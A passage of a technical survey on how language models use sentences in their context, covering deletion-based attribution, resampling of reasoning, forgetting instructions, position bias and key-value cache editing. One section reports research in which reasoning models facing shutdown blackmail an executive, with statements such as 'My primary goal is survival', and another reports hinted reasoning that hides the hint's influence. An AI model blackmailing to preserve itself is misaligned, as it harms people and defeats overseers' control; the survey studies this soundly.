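The left side is the logit of the probability, which can take any value rather than only those between 0 and 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues randomly keep or drop each sentence with equal chance, measure *f*(*v*), and repeat this at least 32 times. They then fit the weights with Lasso, which penalises large weights and so sets most of them to zero. The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is sentence *j*'s score.

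This formula treats text as roughly modular, since it assumes that a sentence adds the same amount to the logit whichever other sentences are present. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both changed the logit by about the sum of the changes from deleting each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that, for any one statement, there were usually only a few sentences whose deletion changed its probability by a factor of at least two.

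A broader test compared the approximation's predictions with the measured effects of random deletions, using two models on two question-answering datasets and one news summarization dataset. The predictions ranked the deletions by effect well when the units were sentences, but less well when they were single words, which depend on each other more strongly. Additivity therefore describes many contexts reasonably well at the sentence level, though a rank correlation can be high even where additivity fails.

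Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which deletion goes wrong in the text itself:

> John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco.

Deleting the second sentence changes the referent of "he" from Charlie to John. This removes the claim about where Charlie lives, and it also turns the claim about Charlie's travels into one about John's, though the wording of that sentence stays the same. A human reader would make the same switch, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

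### Two sentences with the same information

Suppose the customer-service context contains both "status: shipped" and, further down, "the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday". The model answers "no" with probability 0.9 if it has either sentence or both, and with probability 0.1 if it has neither. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so both leave-one-out scores are zero. Deleting both lowers the probability by 0.8.

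Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear approximation to fail in such cases, and the numbers show how. The logit of 0.9 is 2.20 and the logit of 0.1 is −2.20. If the four possible contexts are equally common and we leave out the Lasso penalty, the best linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 2.20, with *b* = −1.10. Converted back to probabilities, its predictions are:

| Sentences present | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
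|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Status line only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Warehouse line only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The fit improves on leave-one-out by identifying both sentences as relevant, but it predicts a noticeable drop from deleting either one alone, when there is none. The rank correlation between the two columns is still 0.82. An exact fit requires another term for the two sentences together, and its weight depends on the pair, so neither sentence has a fixed contribution of its own. The Shapley value, another common measure, averages a sentence's effect over every order in which the sentences could be added. It gives each sentence 0.4, because whichever comes first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing.

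Sentences that work only together produce the opposite error, because their separate scores add up to more than their combined effect. The model needs both the rule about pending orders and the status line to conclude that it can't cancel the order. If the probability of that conclusion is 0.9 with both sentences and 0.1 otherwise, deleting either one lowers it by 0.8, and so does deleting both. Adding the two separate scores would give an impossible drop of 1.6.

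A score of zero is therefore ambiguous. The model may have ignored the sentence, or it may have got the same information elsewhere. In the second case, deleting the status line doesn't remove the information that the order has shipped, because another sentence also conveys it. Either sentence is enough for the answer, so deleting them one at a time leaves the answer unchanged and can't reveal which one the model used.

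### Deleting steps of written reasoning

A model's own reasoning becomes part of its context, and researchers can delete sentences there too, but the model may then write the deleted sentence again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Thought Anchors*, which studied a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

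For each sentence, they cut the text just before it and had the model continue 100 times, then compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Some replacements merely reworded the original, so they used a separate model to score similarity in meaning and kept only the dissimilar ones. Their measure of importance for a sentence *S* with replacement *T* is

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, p(A' \mid T \not\approx S) \;\|\; p(A) \,\big],$$

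where *A* is the final answer with the sentence, *A′* is the final answer with the replacement, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two probability distributions are (zero if they are the same).

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues used an older method, stopping the model after each sentence and making it answer at once, the calculations shifted the answer most. Both results make sense because, even if a calculation is indispensable, the model will carry it out in some form after a researcher deletes it, as long as the plan already calls for it. The model is then a second source of the information, like the warehouse line in the shipping example.

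Even after similar replacements are filtered out, the idea can reappear several sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore repeated the deletion. After each new continuation, they found the later sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it was similar enough, they resampled from that point and checked again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it took until its content no longer reappeared.

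They applied this to a scenario in which a model with access to company email learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of deletion, sooner than any other type of sentence in all four models. Removing them completely hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences were harder to remove and had larger effects. After only one round of deletion, all types of sentence had appeared about equally important.

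The self-preservation result is easier to interpret than the planning result. Macar and colleagues measure the effect of completely removing a sentence's content by selecting continuations in which that content never returns. For plans, this selection depends partly on the outcome, because a continuation that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. The measured effect of a plan's absence may therefore include the effect of whatever else led the model to act differently.

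Another test in the same paper is more relevant to the shipped order, because it removes a source sentence but keeps the text that the model wrote while that sentence was visible. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They identified 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from the first sentence of that reasoning, then from the first two, and so on, 100 times from each point.

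In one experiment, a model reasoned about a question after seeing a hint that a professor favoured (B). Researchers then removed the hint and had the model continue from part of that reasoning. The more of it they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with a gradual rise and no single decisive sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often when the hint was present. The model recomputed all its activations without the hint, so the remaining influence must have come through the words of the reasoning, even though none of them stated that a professor favoured (B).

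In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical apart from the name. Differences in what the model wrote about the candidates accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of White men, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. Deleting the name after the model had written its assessment would leave most of the name's influence in place.

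### Instructions to forget

A user can tell the model to disregard a sentence instead of deleting it. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this with lists that repeatedly gave each of 46 labels, such as "visual art", a new value. The model had to give the last value for each label. As the number of earlier values per label rose from 2 to 399, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. Most wrong answers were values that a later update had replaced.

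Wang and Sun then inserted instructions to forget all previous updates to a label, after most of the outdated values and before the final ones. With 100 updates per label, this raised accuracy by less than ten points. The wrong answers now clustered around values that came just before the instruction, so the instruction had apparently drawn the model towards the values it was told to forget.

Wang and Sun had much more success when they inserted a simulated exchange in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant gave them, and the user started a new task with the remaining updates. Gemini Flash 2.0 then did as well with 150 updates as it had previously done with 30 to 45. The exchange reduces the influence of everything before it, so it isn't equivalent to forgetting one proposition. But the result does show that the outdated values had not made the later ones unusable.

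In *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic cases, using 2,000 conversations in which a model should drop some information and keep the rest. Models that did well without the unwanted information struggled when it was present, and models that remembered the conversation well were not correspondingly good at forgetting parts of it. Deleting the unwanted turns therefore has a different effect from telling the model to disregard them.

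A model that obeys an instruction to forget information may still have it. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2025) trained models to forget specified knowledge on request and found that the decision to forget appeared only at the last layer. They describe the models as pretending to forget. This kind of obedience changes the model's output but leaves most of the earlier processing intact, so it fails Woodward's requirement that the intervention alone should determine whether the model has the information.

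### Separating a sentence's content from side effects

Deleting sentences shortens the context, which can be controlled for by substituting neutral text of equal length. But deletion can also leave text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) separated the effect of this unfamiliarity from that of losing information by training small models from scratch on altered Wikipedia articles. They changed the earlier part of the context, for instance by deleting every word except the nouns, and added padding at the start to keep the length constant.

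Models trained on text with missing words lost only 20 per cent of the benefit that the extra context normally brought to predicting the next 256 tokens. Deleting words had a far larger effect on a model without this training, evidently in large part because the input was unfamiliar. O'Connor and Andreas concluded that the detailed propositional content of distant text mattered little for predicting the next word, but they warned that results might be very different for question answering. A status line can have almost no effect on average next-word prediction and still determine the correct answer to whether a customer can cancel.

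Added sentences can be out of place too. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, into the blackmail reasoning, the next stretch of text showed no response in 24.5 per cent of cases, compared with 11.4 per cent for sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point. The model's own sentences also changed the rate of blackmail much more, so an experimenter who used only handwritten sentences would have underestimated how much the content mattered.

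Deleting random sentences provides a baseline. If removing any sentence of similar length shifts the answer by five points, a five-point shift after removing the status line is not evidence that the model used the order's status. Experiments also need repeated sampling, because most systems choose each token partly at random. Suppose a model gives an answer half the time. Over 100 runs, the observed rate has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7, so a ten-point difference could easily arise by chance. Some of the 40 questions that Macar and colleagues selected for a ten-point effect may therefore have met that threshold partly by chance, though the later rise in hinted answers comes from fresh samples.

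### Interference with separate sentences

A distractor's effect on a model's answer doesn't show that the model fails to store propositions separately, because interference can also arise when the model reads what it has stored. Suppose an attention head processes the question about cancelling, and its match scores after exponentiation are 9 for "shipped" and 1 for everything else combined. "Shipped" then gets 9/10 of the weight. If we add a line about another customer's order with the status "pending" and a score of 8, the weight on "shipped" drops to 9/18, or one half, even though its key and value haven't changed.

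Because of the causal mask, no sentence after the status line can change the status line's cache rows in any layer. If such a sentence leads the model to the wrong answer, the error must come from the later states or from how the model uses the earlier rows.

In *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, Li and Wang gave models several related items and had them elaborate on one. Recall of the other items fell by 11.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and by 24.9 points in the 72-billion-parameter version. The elaboration came after the items, so it left their key-value activations unchanged. A later prompt to list every item by name reversed the loss. In the larger model, a list of the names recovered 98 per cent of the loss when it came after the elaboration and none when it came before, so the model had kept the information but failed to retrieve it.

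Training also reduces interference. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for identifying the helpful information in its context as well as for correct answers, and its average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 33.4. This is consistent with the model having trouble selecting relevant information, but better selection doesn't establish that the model stores each sentence's information separately.

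Interference also affects people, but in a somewhat different pattern. Wang and Sun cite research in which human recall of the latest value stopped getting worse after a certain number of updates, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling, in many cases to near zero. In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that early information displaced recent information more than the reverse in all 39 models they tested. They say human memory typically shows the opposite.

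These differences matter for how well models use a long context, but they have little bearing on propositional modularity, which is compatible with some beliefs being hard to recall when others are present. For example, a person may write a friend's old address on an envelope and then remember the move, even though they had a belief about the new address all along.

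## Experiments that move sentences or change their distance

Moving a sentence can change its effect on the answer even when its wording stays the same. This might be surprising if each sentence in a context supplied one discrete piece of information. Position also matters for deletion, because removing one sentence changes how far others are from the question.

The order of sentences is sometimes part of the information. If a log contains "status: pending" and then "status: shipped", the package has shipped, but swapping the lines would suggest that it is pending. The most useful tests therefore move material whose order doesn't affect the meaning, such as a set of retrieved documents or the premises of a logical argument.

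### Answers in the middle of a long context

Nelson Liu and colleagues drew attention to this problem with *Lost in the Middle* (2023). *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes their two tests. In one, a model answered a question using a set of documents, and the researchers varied the position of the only document that contained the answer. In the other, the model looked up the value for a given key in a long file. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant text was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points.

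Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, with 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. For the seven larger models it was 2.1 to 3.5 points, including 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Most models still showed a U-shape, but some of the remaining gap may be chance, since 2.1 points is only about ten questions in 500. The curves were even flatter when two DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

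Other tests still produce large drops. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a primary-school arithmetic problem at the end or in the middle of a long context made up of similar problems, either unanswered or with worked solutions. Each figure below is the percentage of 50 problems that a model solved.

| Model | Unanswered, 8,000 tokens: end | Middle | Middle and end | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens: end | Middle |
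|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98 | 22 | 98 | 96 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 96 | 100 | 96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 | 94 | 96 |

Position alone doesn't explain these drops. When the surrounding text was ordinary prose, MiMo-v2-Flash scored two points higher with the problem in the middle than at the end, even at 64,000 tokens. Among the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested first, 76 per cent of wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22 per cent when it was at the end. They concede that the effect may be interference from distractors. When the context is full of unanswered problems, position may also indicate which one the user wants solved.

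The pattern also varies with the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long contexts, found the usual weakness in the middle of the context for questions about words and paragraphs. But when models had to choose a missing sentence, most did best in the middle, apparently by relying on surface overlaps and simple connecting words.

### The order of premises

The order of premises doesn't change what logically follows from them, but *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models did best when the premises appeared in the order the proof used them. Accuracy fell by more than 30 per cent when a model had to go back and forth through the problem. People also prefer premises in a helpful order, but the models were much more sensitive to order.

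In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models lists of facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Reshuffling the facts changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting them, for instance as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. The small effect of reshuffling doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the original facts were already in random order, so neither the original nor the reshuffled list followed the steps of a proof. A model could also answer from a single fact about a person at one end, without working through the whole line.

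Order still affects some reasoning models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that order had significant effects on every type of logic problem it tested, and that shuffling improved performance on one type. The paper's explanation is that shuffling breaks up misleading patterns that neighbouring clauses can form. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most models, and researchers have seen a similar effect in people.

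At the other extreme, *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning and asked models to extract the answer. Shuffling did not change the accuracy of two large models on a set of difficult science questions. The lines already contained the results of the reasoning, so the models had much less to work out. Order seems to matter more when a model still has to combine the premises.

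### Routes through the layers

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces position bias to two parts of the transformer, the causal mask and the positional encoding. The other operations treat a token the same way at every position.

The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the end of the text. Suppose a network has three tokens and two layers, and each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. Information from token 1 can reach the final vector of token 3 in three ways: it can move in the first layer, move in the second, or pass through token 2. Token 2 has two routes and token 3 has one. Multiplying the attention weights along each route and adding the results gives each token's share of that final vector:

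| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Three layers | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the previous vector | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the trend in the first three rows. In a network with only attention layers, the first token's share approaches one as the number of layers grows. In a real transformer, residual connections add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. The last row includes a simple version of these connections, and the shares become U-shaped.

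Rotary position encoding makes the match between two tokens depend on their distance. Wu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this causes attention within a layer to decline gradually with distance. The decline favors nearby tokens in each layer, whereas the accumulation of routes across layers favors early tokens.

Researchers disagree about where the U-shape comes from. In the small networks that Wu and colleagues trained, it appeared only when the training data favoured both the beginning and the end. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network before any training, with or without rotary encoding, and attributes it to the causal mask and residual connections. But Wu and colleagues measured how accurately trained networks retrieved an item, whereas Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change to each input vector affected the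 last one, and notes that this isn't a direct measure of retrieval.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) predicts each token's influence from the combined effects of the causal mask, residual connections and positional encoding. Across 30 pairings of models and datasets, its predictions had an average discrepancy of 0.09 from the measured influence, compared with 0.62 for predictions from attention alone. The design evidently creates a bias toward some positions, but training can counteract it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long text largely removed its weakness in using information from the middle.

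### Length without distraction

Moving a sentence away from the question usually means inserting other text between them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of that text. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. To check retrieval, they separately asked the models to recite the problem word for word. When the inserted text was essays, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 per cent.

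They then reduced the distraction in three ways, using Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

- **Blank text between the evidence and the question.** With 30,000 blank tokens, accuracy fell by at least 7 points on every task, and by 48 points for Llama on adding up three variables from a list.
- **Blank text before both.** The evidence now stood directly before the question, but accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.
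- **Masked text between them.** The models could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but a gap remained in the position numbers. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, Llama lost between 19.6 and 50 points, depending on the task, and Mistral between 7.9 and 34.

Du and colleagues conclude that length itself reduces accuracy, but "length" here includes both added distance and added tokens. In the masked condition, the extra tokens contribute nothing, so the loss must come from distance. When the blank text comes first, the evidence and the question are as far apart as in the short problem, and rotary encoding depends only on distances. The loss must then come mainly from the blank tokens, which can take attention and add to the vectors, or from the greater distance to the start of the context.

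These models are small and no longer recent, and the larger commercial models in the same study generally lost less on the tests with blank text. Removing one short sentence is also likely to have a much smaller effect. With the shortest masked gap, 3,750 tokens, Llama lost at most 11.3 points. If the loss grew linearly from zero, a 20-token gap would lower the score by about 0.06 points. Deleting a long document could have a larger effect, and deleting even one sentence could change the answer when the model gives two answers almost equal probability.

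### What a deletion moves

Suppose that, in the customer-service context, the rule about pending orders ends at token 100. The status line occupies tokens 101 to 120, the guidelines run to token 500, and the question starts at token 501. Deleting the 20-token status line and recomputing changes some distances but leaves others the same:

| Distance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From token 50, in the rule, to the question | 451 | 431 |
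| From token 300, in the guidelines, to the question | 201 | 201 |
| From token 50 to token 300 | 250 | 230 |

Everything before the deleted line moves 20 tokens closer to the question, and everything after it stays at the same distance. (The table names tokens by their original positions.)

The effect of this shift on attention depends on which parts of the vectors a head uses, because rotary encoding turns different parts at different speeds. In the original design, the slowest part turns by about 0.0001 radians per token and the fastest by 1 radian. For a query and key that would score a perfect 1 at distance zero, moving the rule from 451 to 431 tokens away changes the slowest part's score from 0.9990 to 0.9991, but the fastest part's score from 0.18 to −0.82. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models rely mainly on the slow parts, which suggests that the shift often has little effect.

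The side effect also depends on the deleted sentence's position. Deleting the first sentence of a context doesn't change any remaining sentence's distance to the question, while deleting the last one before the question brings all of them closer. Comparing leave-one-out scores therefore means comparing deletions with different side effects as well as different contents.

One control masks the status line from the beginning of prefill and keeps the original position numbers, so the rule stays 451 tokens from the question. Any difference between this run and ordinary recomputation comes from closing the gap. Du and colleagues used the same kind of masking, but they masked filler instead of the sentence under test.

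Rearranging the text around a sentence can change a model's answer even when the sentence itself stays in place. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 answer options, most of which the models rated very unlikely when judging each option separately. Shuffling the other options while leaving the three most plausible in place changed 15.3 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0 per cent of Gemma 4 12B's. Shuffling only those three changed about as many (14.0 and 7.2 per cent).

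### Making order irrelevant

Some researchers change the model so that the order of passages cannot affect its answer. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) gives all the passages the same position numbers and blocks attention between them. The shared numbers aren't enough on their own because, under the causal mask, a later passage can still attend to an earlier one but not the reverse.

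*Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced this combination for text under the name Set-Based Prompting. The method guarantees that order has no effect and needs no training, but it gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input and prevents it from connecting passages while processing them. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, noted that this can make answers worse and improved accuracy by training models on such input.

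Set-LLM (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) also uses shared positions and blocks attention between passages. It replaces the causal mask for the rest of the prompt, so the model needs further training. It has to run at higher numerical precision because rounding would otherwise let the order of the passages affect the result.

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, needs no training and lets every document attend to every other. For each document, PINE treats the most relevant of the others as the nearest, whatever their order in the prompt. With 20 documents, it took about eight times as long as ordinary processing. Compared with the average for ordinary processing over different document orders, PINE's accuracy was 1.2 points higher with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20.

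With Set-Based Prompting, removing one passage leaves the cache rows of the other passages unchanged, because none of them could attend to it. This brings deletion much closer to a clean intervention, but the rows for a passage beginning "He sometimes visits San Francisco" can no longer include information from another passage about who "he" is. With PINE, every document's rows can depend on all the other documents, so removing one can change the rows of all the rest. A model can therefore be completely unaffected by the order of documents and still mix information between them thoroughly.

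### Discrete states and ease of access

If a proposition's effect depends on the position of its sentence, the model may not hold the proposition as a discrete state. Alternatively, the model may hold it as a discrete state but use it more easily from some positions than from others. As with interference, propositional modularity is compatible with the second possibility.

Much of the evidence on retrieval favours the second explanation. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant text from a long context, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original context, this raised its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. To recite the text, the model must still have been able to recover it from the long context. Zhang and colleagues' result with a second copy of the problem is weaker evidence, because the model may have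 used the copy at the end. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) adds that text in the middle may be hard to use but still be used, and that removing it can remove the answer.

Attention may be part of the reason models have difficulty using information in the middle of a context. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a method that moves a dummy passage through every position to measure how much attention each position attracts regardless of content. According to Chowdhury, subtracting this positional component significantly improved the use of information in the middle. The correction changes how the model reads the context but adds no information to it.

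Moving a premise can also change what the model stores, so ease of access doesn't fully explain the effects of premise order. When the rule about pending orders comes before the status line, the causal mask prevents the rule's cache rows from reflecting the status. If the status line comes first, those rows can reflect the status, and perhaps the conclusion that the order can't be cancelled. Moving the status line therefore changes where the model can combine the two sentences.

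Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that models can give the same correct answer wherever a sentence stands without storing its information in the same way. Tao gave 16 models problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list of rules, and arranged the rules in 50 different orders. For each order, Tao averaged the models' vectors over 100 problems, then compared the differences between these averages with the variation among problems in the same order. More accurate models tended to represent the orders more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 across three versions of the task. This doesn't show that distinguishing the orders improved their reasoning, and the measure may partly reflect superficial information about position.

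## Experiments that delete one sentence from the key-value cache

To separate the effect of the text from that of the stored activations, researchers can let a model read the whole context, then alter only the cache rows of one sentence. They then check whether the later rows still lead to the old answer. In 2026, one study overwrote the sentence's rows, another deleted them and a third hid them.

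### Overwriting one field

Li tested prompts in which the value of one field determines what a customer-service model should do. In one prompt, the field is the customer's account role, which appears near the top. A rule below it allows the model to issue a refund to a "verified_admin" but requires it to escalate the case for a "suspended_user". The prompt then includes thirty unrelated rules, a list of tools and a refund request, and the model must name its next action.

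Li compared four versions of the cache:

- **Stale:** everything comes from the prompt with the old role.
- **Field-only:** the role has new rows, but all the later rows are old. The role takes up two of about 958 tokens.
- **Full-downstream:** the role and everything after it have new rows.
- **Oracle:** the model has read the prompt with the new role from the beginning.

If *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the new action to the old one, the recovery of the decision is

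$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{edited}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{oracle}} - m_{\text{stale}}}.$$

A recovery of 0 means that the edit changed nothing, and 1 means that it worked as well as a fresh prompt.

The field-only cache recovered −0.028 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.005 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 in Mistral-7B. The models mostly produced the old decision, even though the field's own rows held the new value. The full-downstream cache necessarily recovered 1.0, because the causal mask means the rows before the field were already correct, and recomputing the rest reproduces the oracle cache.

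### A stored conclusion or a copied word

The later rows could contain a copy of the old role or what the model had concluded from it. To find out which, Li kept the role fixed at "verified_admin" and changed only the name of the role that the rule forbids the model to serve. The refund can go ahead if the rule names "suspended_user", but the model must escalate if it names "verified_admin".

Li then copied the rows after the changed word from one prompt's cache into the other's. This switched the decision almost completely in three models (a recovery of 0.998 to 1.009), while copying only the changed word's row had almost no effect (−0.007 to 0.007). The account role was the same in both prompts, so a copy of it can't explain the switch. But the switch could still come from a copy of the rule's changed word, which the model might combine with the role when it answers.

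Another of Li's tests makes it less likely that copying is the whole explanation. Li averaged the difference in the residual stream between cases with opposite conclusions across several scenarios, then applied it to a scenario left out of the average. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the vector at one position along this direction recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. A verdict such as "refuse" could carry over to another scenario, but a word from one scenario's rule probably would not. The recovery was only 0.10 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.07 in Mistral-7B, however, so this shared direction accounts for only part of what the later rows contribute.

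Li also measured how many positions were needed. Copying the eight most influential later positions from the oracle cache recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, while copying eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. In the account-role prompt, the most influential positions included the punctuation at the end of the rule and the words that introduce the answer. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, on a task about cancelling orders, eight chosen positions recovered about 0.95, but eight random ones recovered about half, so the information was apparently spread across more positions.

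Li also inserted a "false note" by replacing later rows with rows from a prompt with the opposite conclusion, leaving the field and everything before it unchanged. The models' decisions matched the inserted rows rather than the field (a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02). Replacing all the later rows adds little to the first result, because it creates much the same mixture as the field-only cache, with one value in the field and the consequences of another after it. Li's finding that eight inserted positions were enough to reverse the decision in most cases is more informative.

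In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) had already traced information moving away from the word that introduced it. They studied ALBERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", replacing the last word with "available" changes who "he" refers to. Swapping that word's vectors between the two versions strongly affected the model's choice of referent when done in early layers, but the effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at other positions began to affect the choice from layers 6 and 7. In this sentence those positions included the comma, although final full stops had no systematic effect across sentences.

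If the later rows do contain the old conclusion, the field-only edit isn't a clean intervention, because it changes the premise but leaves the conclusion drawn from the old one. Egan's example of Henry and the phone doesn't have this mismatch.

### Writing out reasoning after the edit

These results come from models that answer immediately. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, the field-only edit recovered the decision completely (1.00, versus 0.00 without reasoning). Each reasoning token can attend to the field's updated rows. If the model writes that the account is suspended, that statement adds its own rows to the cache, and the final answer can attend to those too.

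In one recorded run, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the field-only edit before it decided to escalate, compared with 249 when it read the new prompt from the beginning. The edit is less reliable in models whose reasoning doesn't return to the field. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li found that appending a correction to the prompt worked significantly better than the edit.

The effect of an edit therefore depends on whether the model reasons before or after it. Reasoning that the model wrote before a deletion can preserve the deleted sentence's influence, as in the hint experiments of Macar and colleagues, but a model that reasons after an edit can replace a conclusion based on the old value.

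### Erasing a span as if it had never appeared

Li replaced one value with another, so the edited cache contained information about both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, studied deletion without a replacement. They divide a context *x* into a prefix *p*, a span to erase *e* and a suffix *s*. With ⊕ for joining texts, the original and the edited context are

$$x = p \oplus e \oplus s, \qquad \tilde{x} = p \oplus s .$$

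Erasing succeeds if the model behaves as though the span had never appeared. For any request *u* and any response *a* that the model would be likely to give after reading the edited context, this means

$$P(a \mid \widehat{KV}, u) \approx P(a \mid KV(\tilde{x}), u),$$

where the cache on the left is the altered one and the cache on the right comes from the edited text. The definition requires the same behaviour, not the same cache.

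The span can influence an answer by two routes. The model may attend to the span's own rows, or it may attend to suffix rows that it computed while the span was visible. Li and colleagues compared several methods that deal with these routes differently:

- **Full recomputation** closes both routes.
- **Delete-and-shift**, another name for compaction, closes only the first route. As *PatchKV* (2026) also points out, a word with a corrected position can still depend on text that is no longer there.
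- **Instruction-only forgetting** leaves the cache alone and tells the model to ignore the span.
- **Local repair** recomputes 15 per cent of the suffix, either next to the span or next to the question.
- **KVEraser**, their own method, puts trained vectors in place of the span's rows and leaves the suffix rows as they are. Training adjusts these vectors so that the model gives the answer it would have given without the span.

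One test hid two sentences, called "needles", in a long text of irrelevant essays. Each needle gave a "magic number" for the same random key. The researchers erased the earlier needle and asked the model for all the key's numbers, so only the later number was correct. In the other test, they inserted a misleading 100-token passage into long documents and asked questions about the documents. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with three question-answering datasets on the right.

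| Method | Needle, 1,000 tokens | Needle, 32,000 tokens | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete-and-shift | 0 | 3 | 78.9 | 63.2 | 72.5 |
| Instruction only | 5 | 51 | 64.4 | 32.6 | 44.9 |
| Local repair next to the span | 22 | 29 | 86.5 | 79.0 | 91.3 |
| Local repair next to the question | 26 | 27 | 79.3 | 63.2 | 72.5 |
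| KVEraser | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 89.5 | 94.2 |

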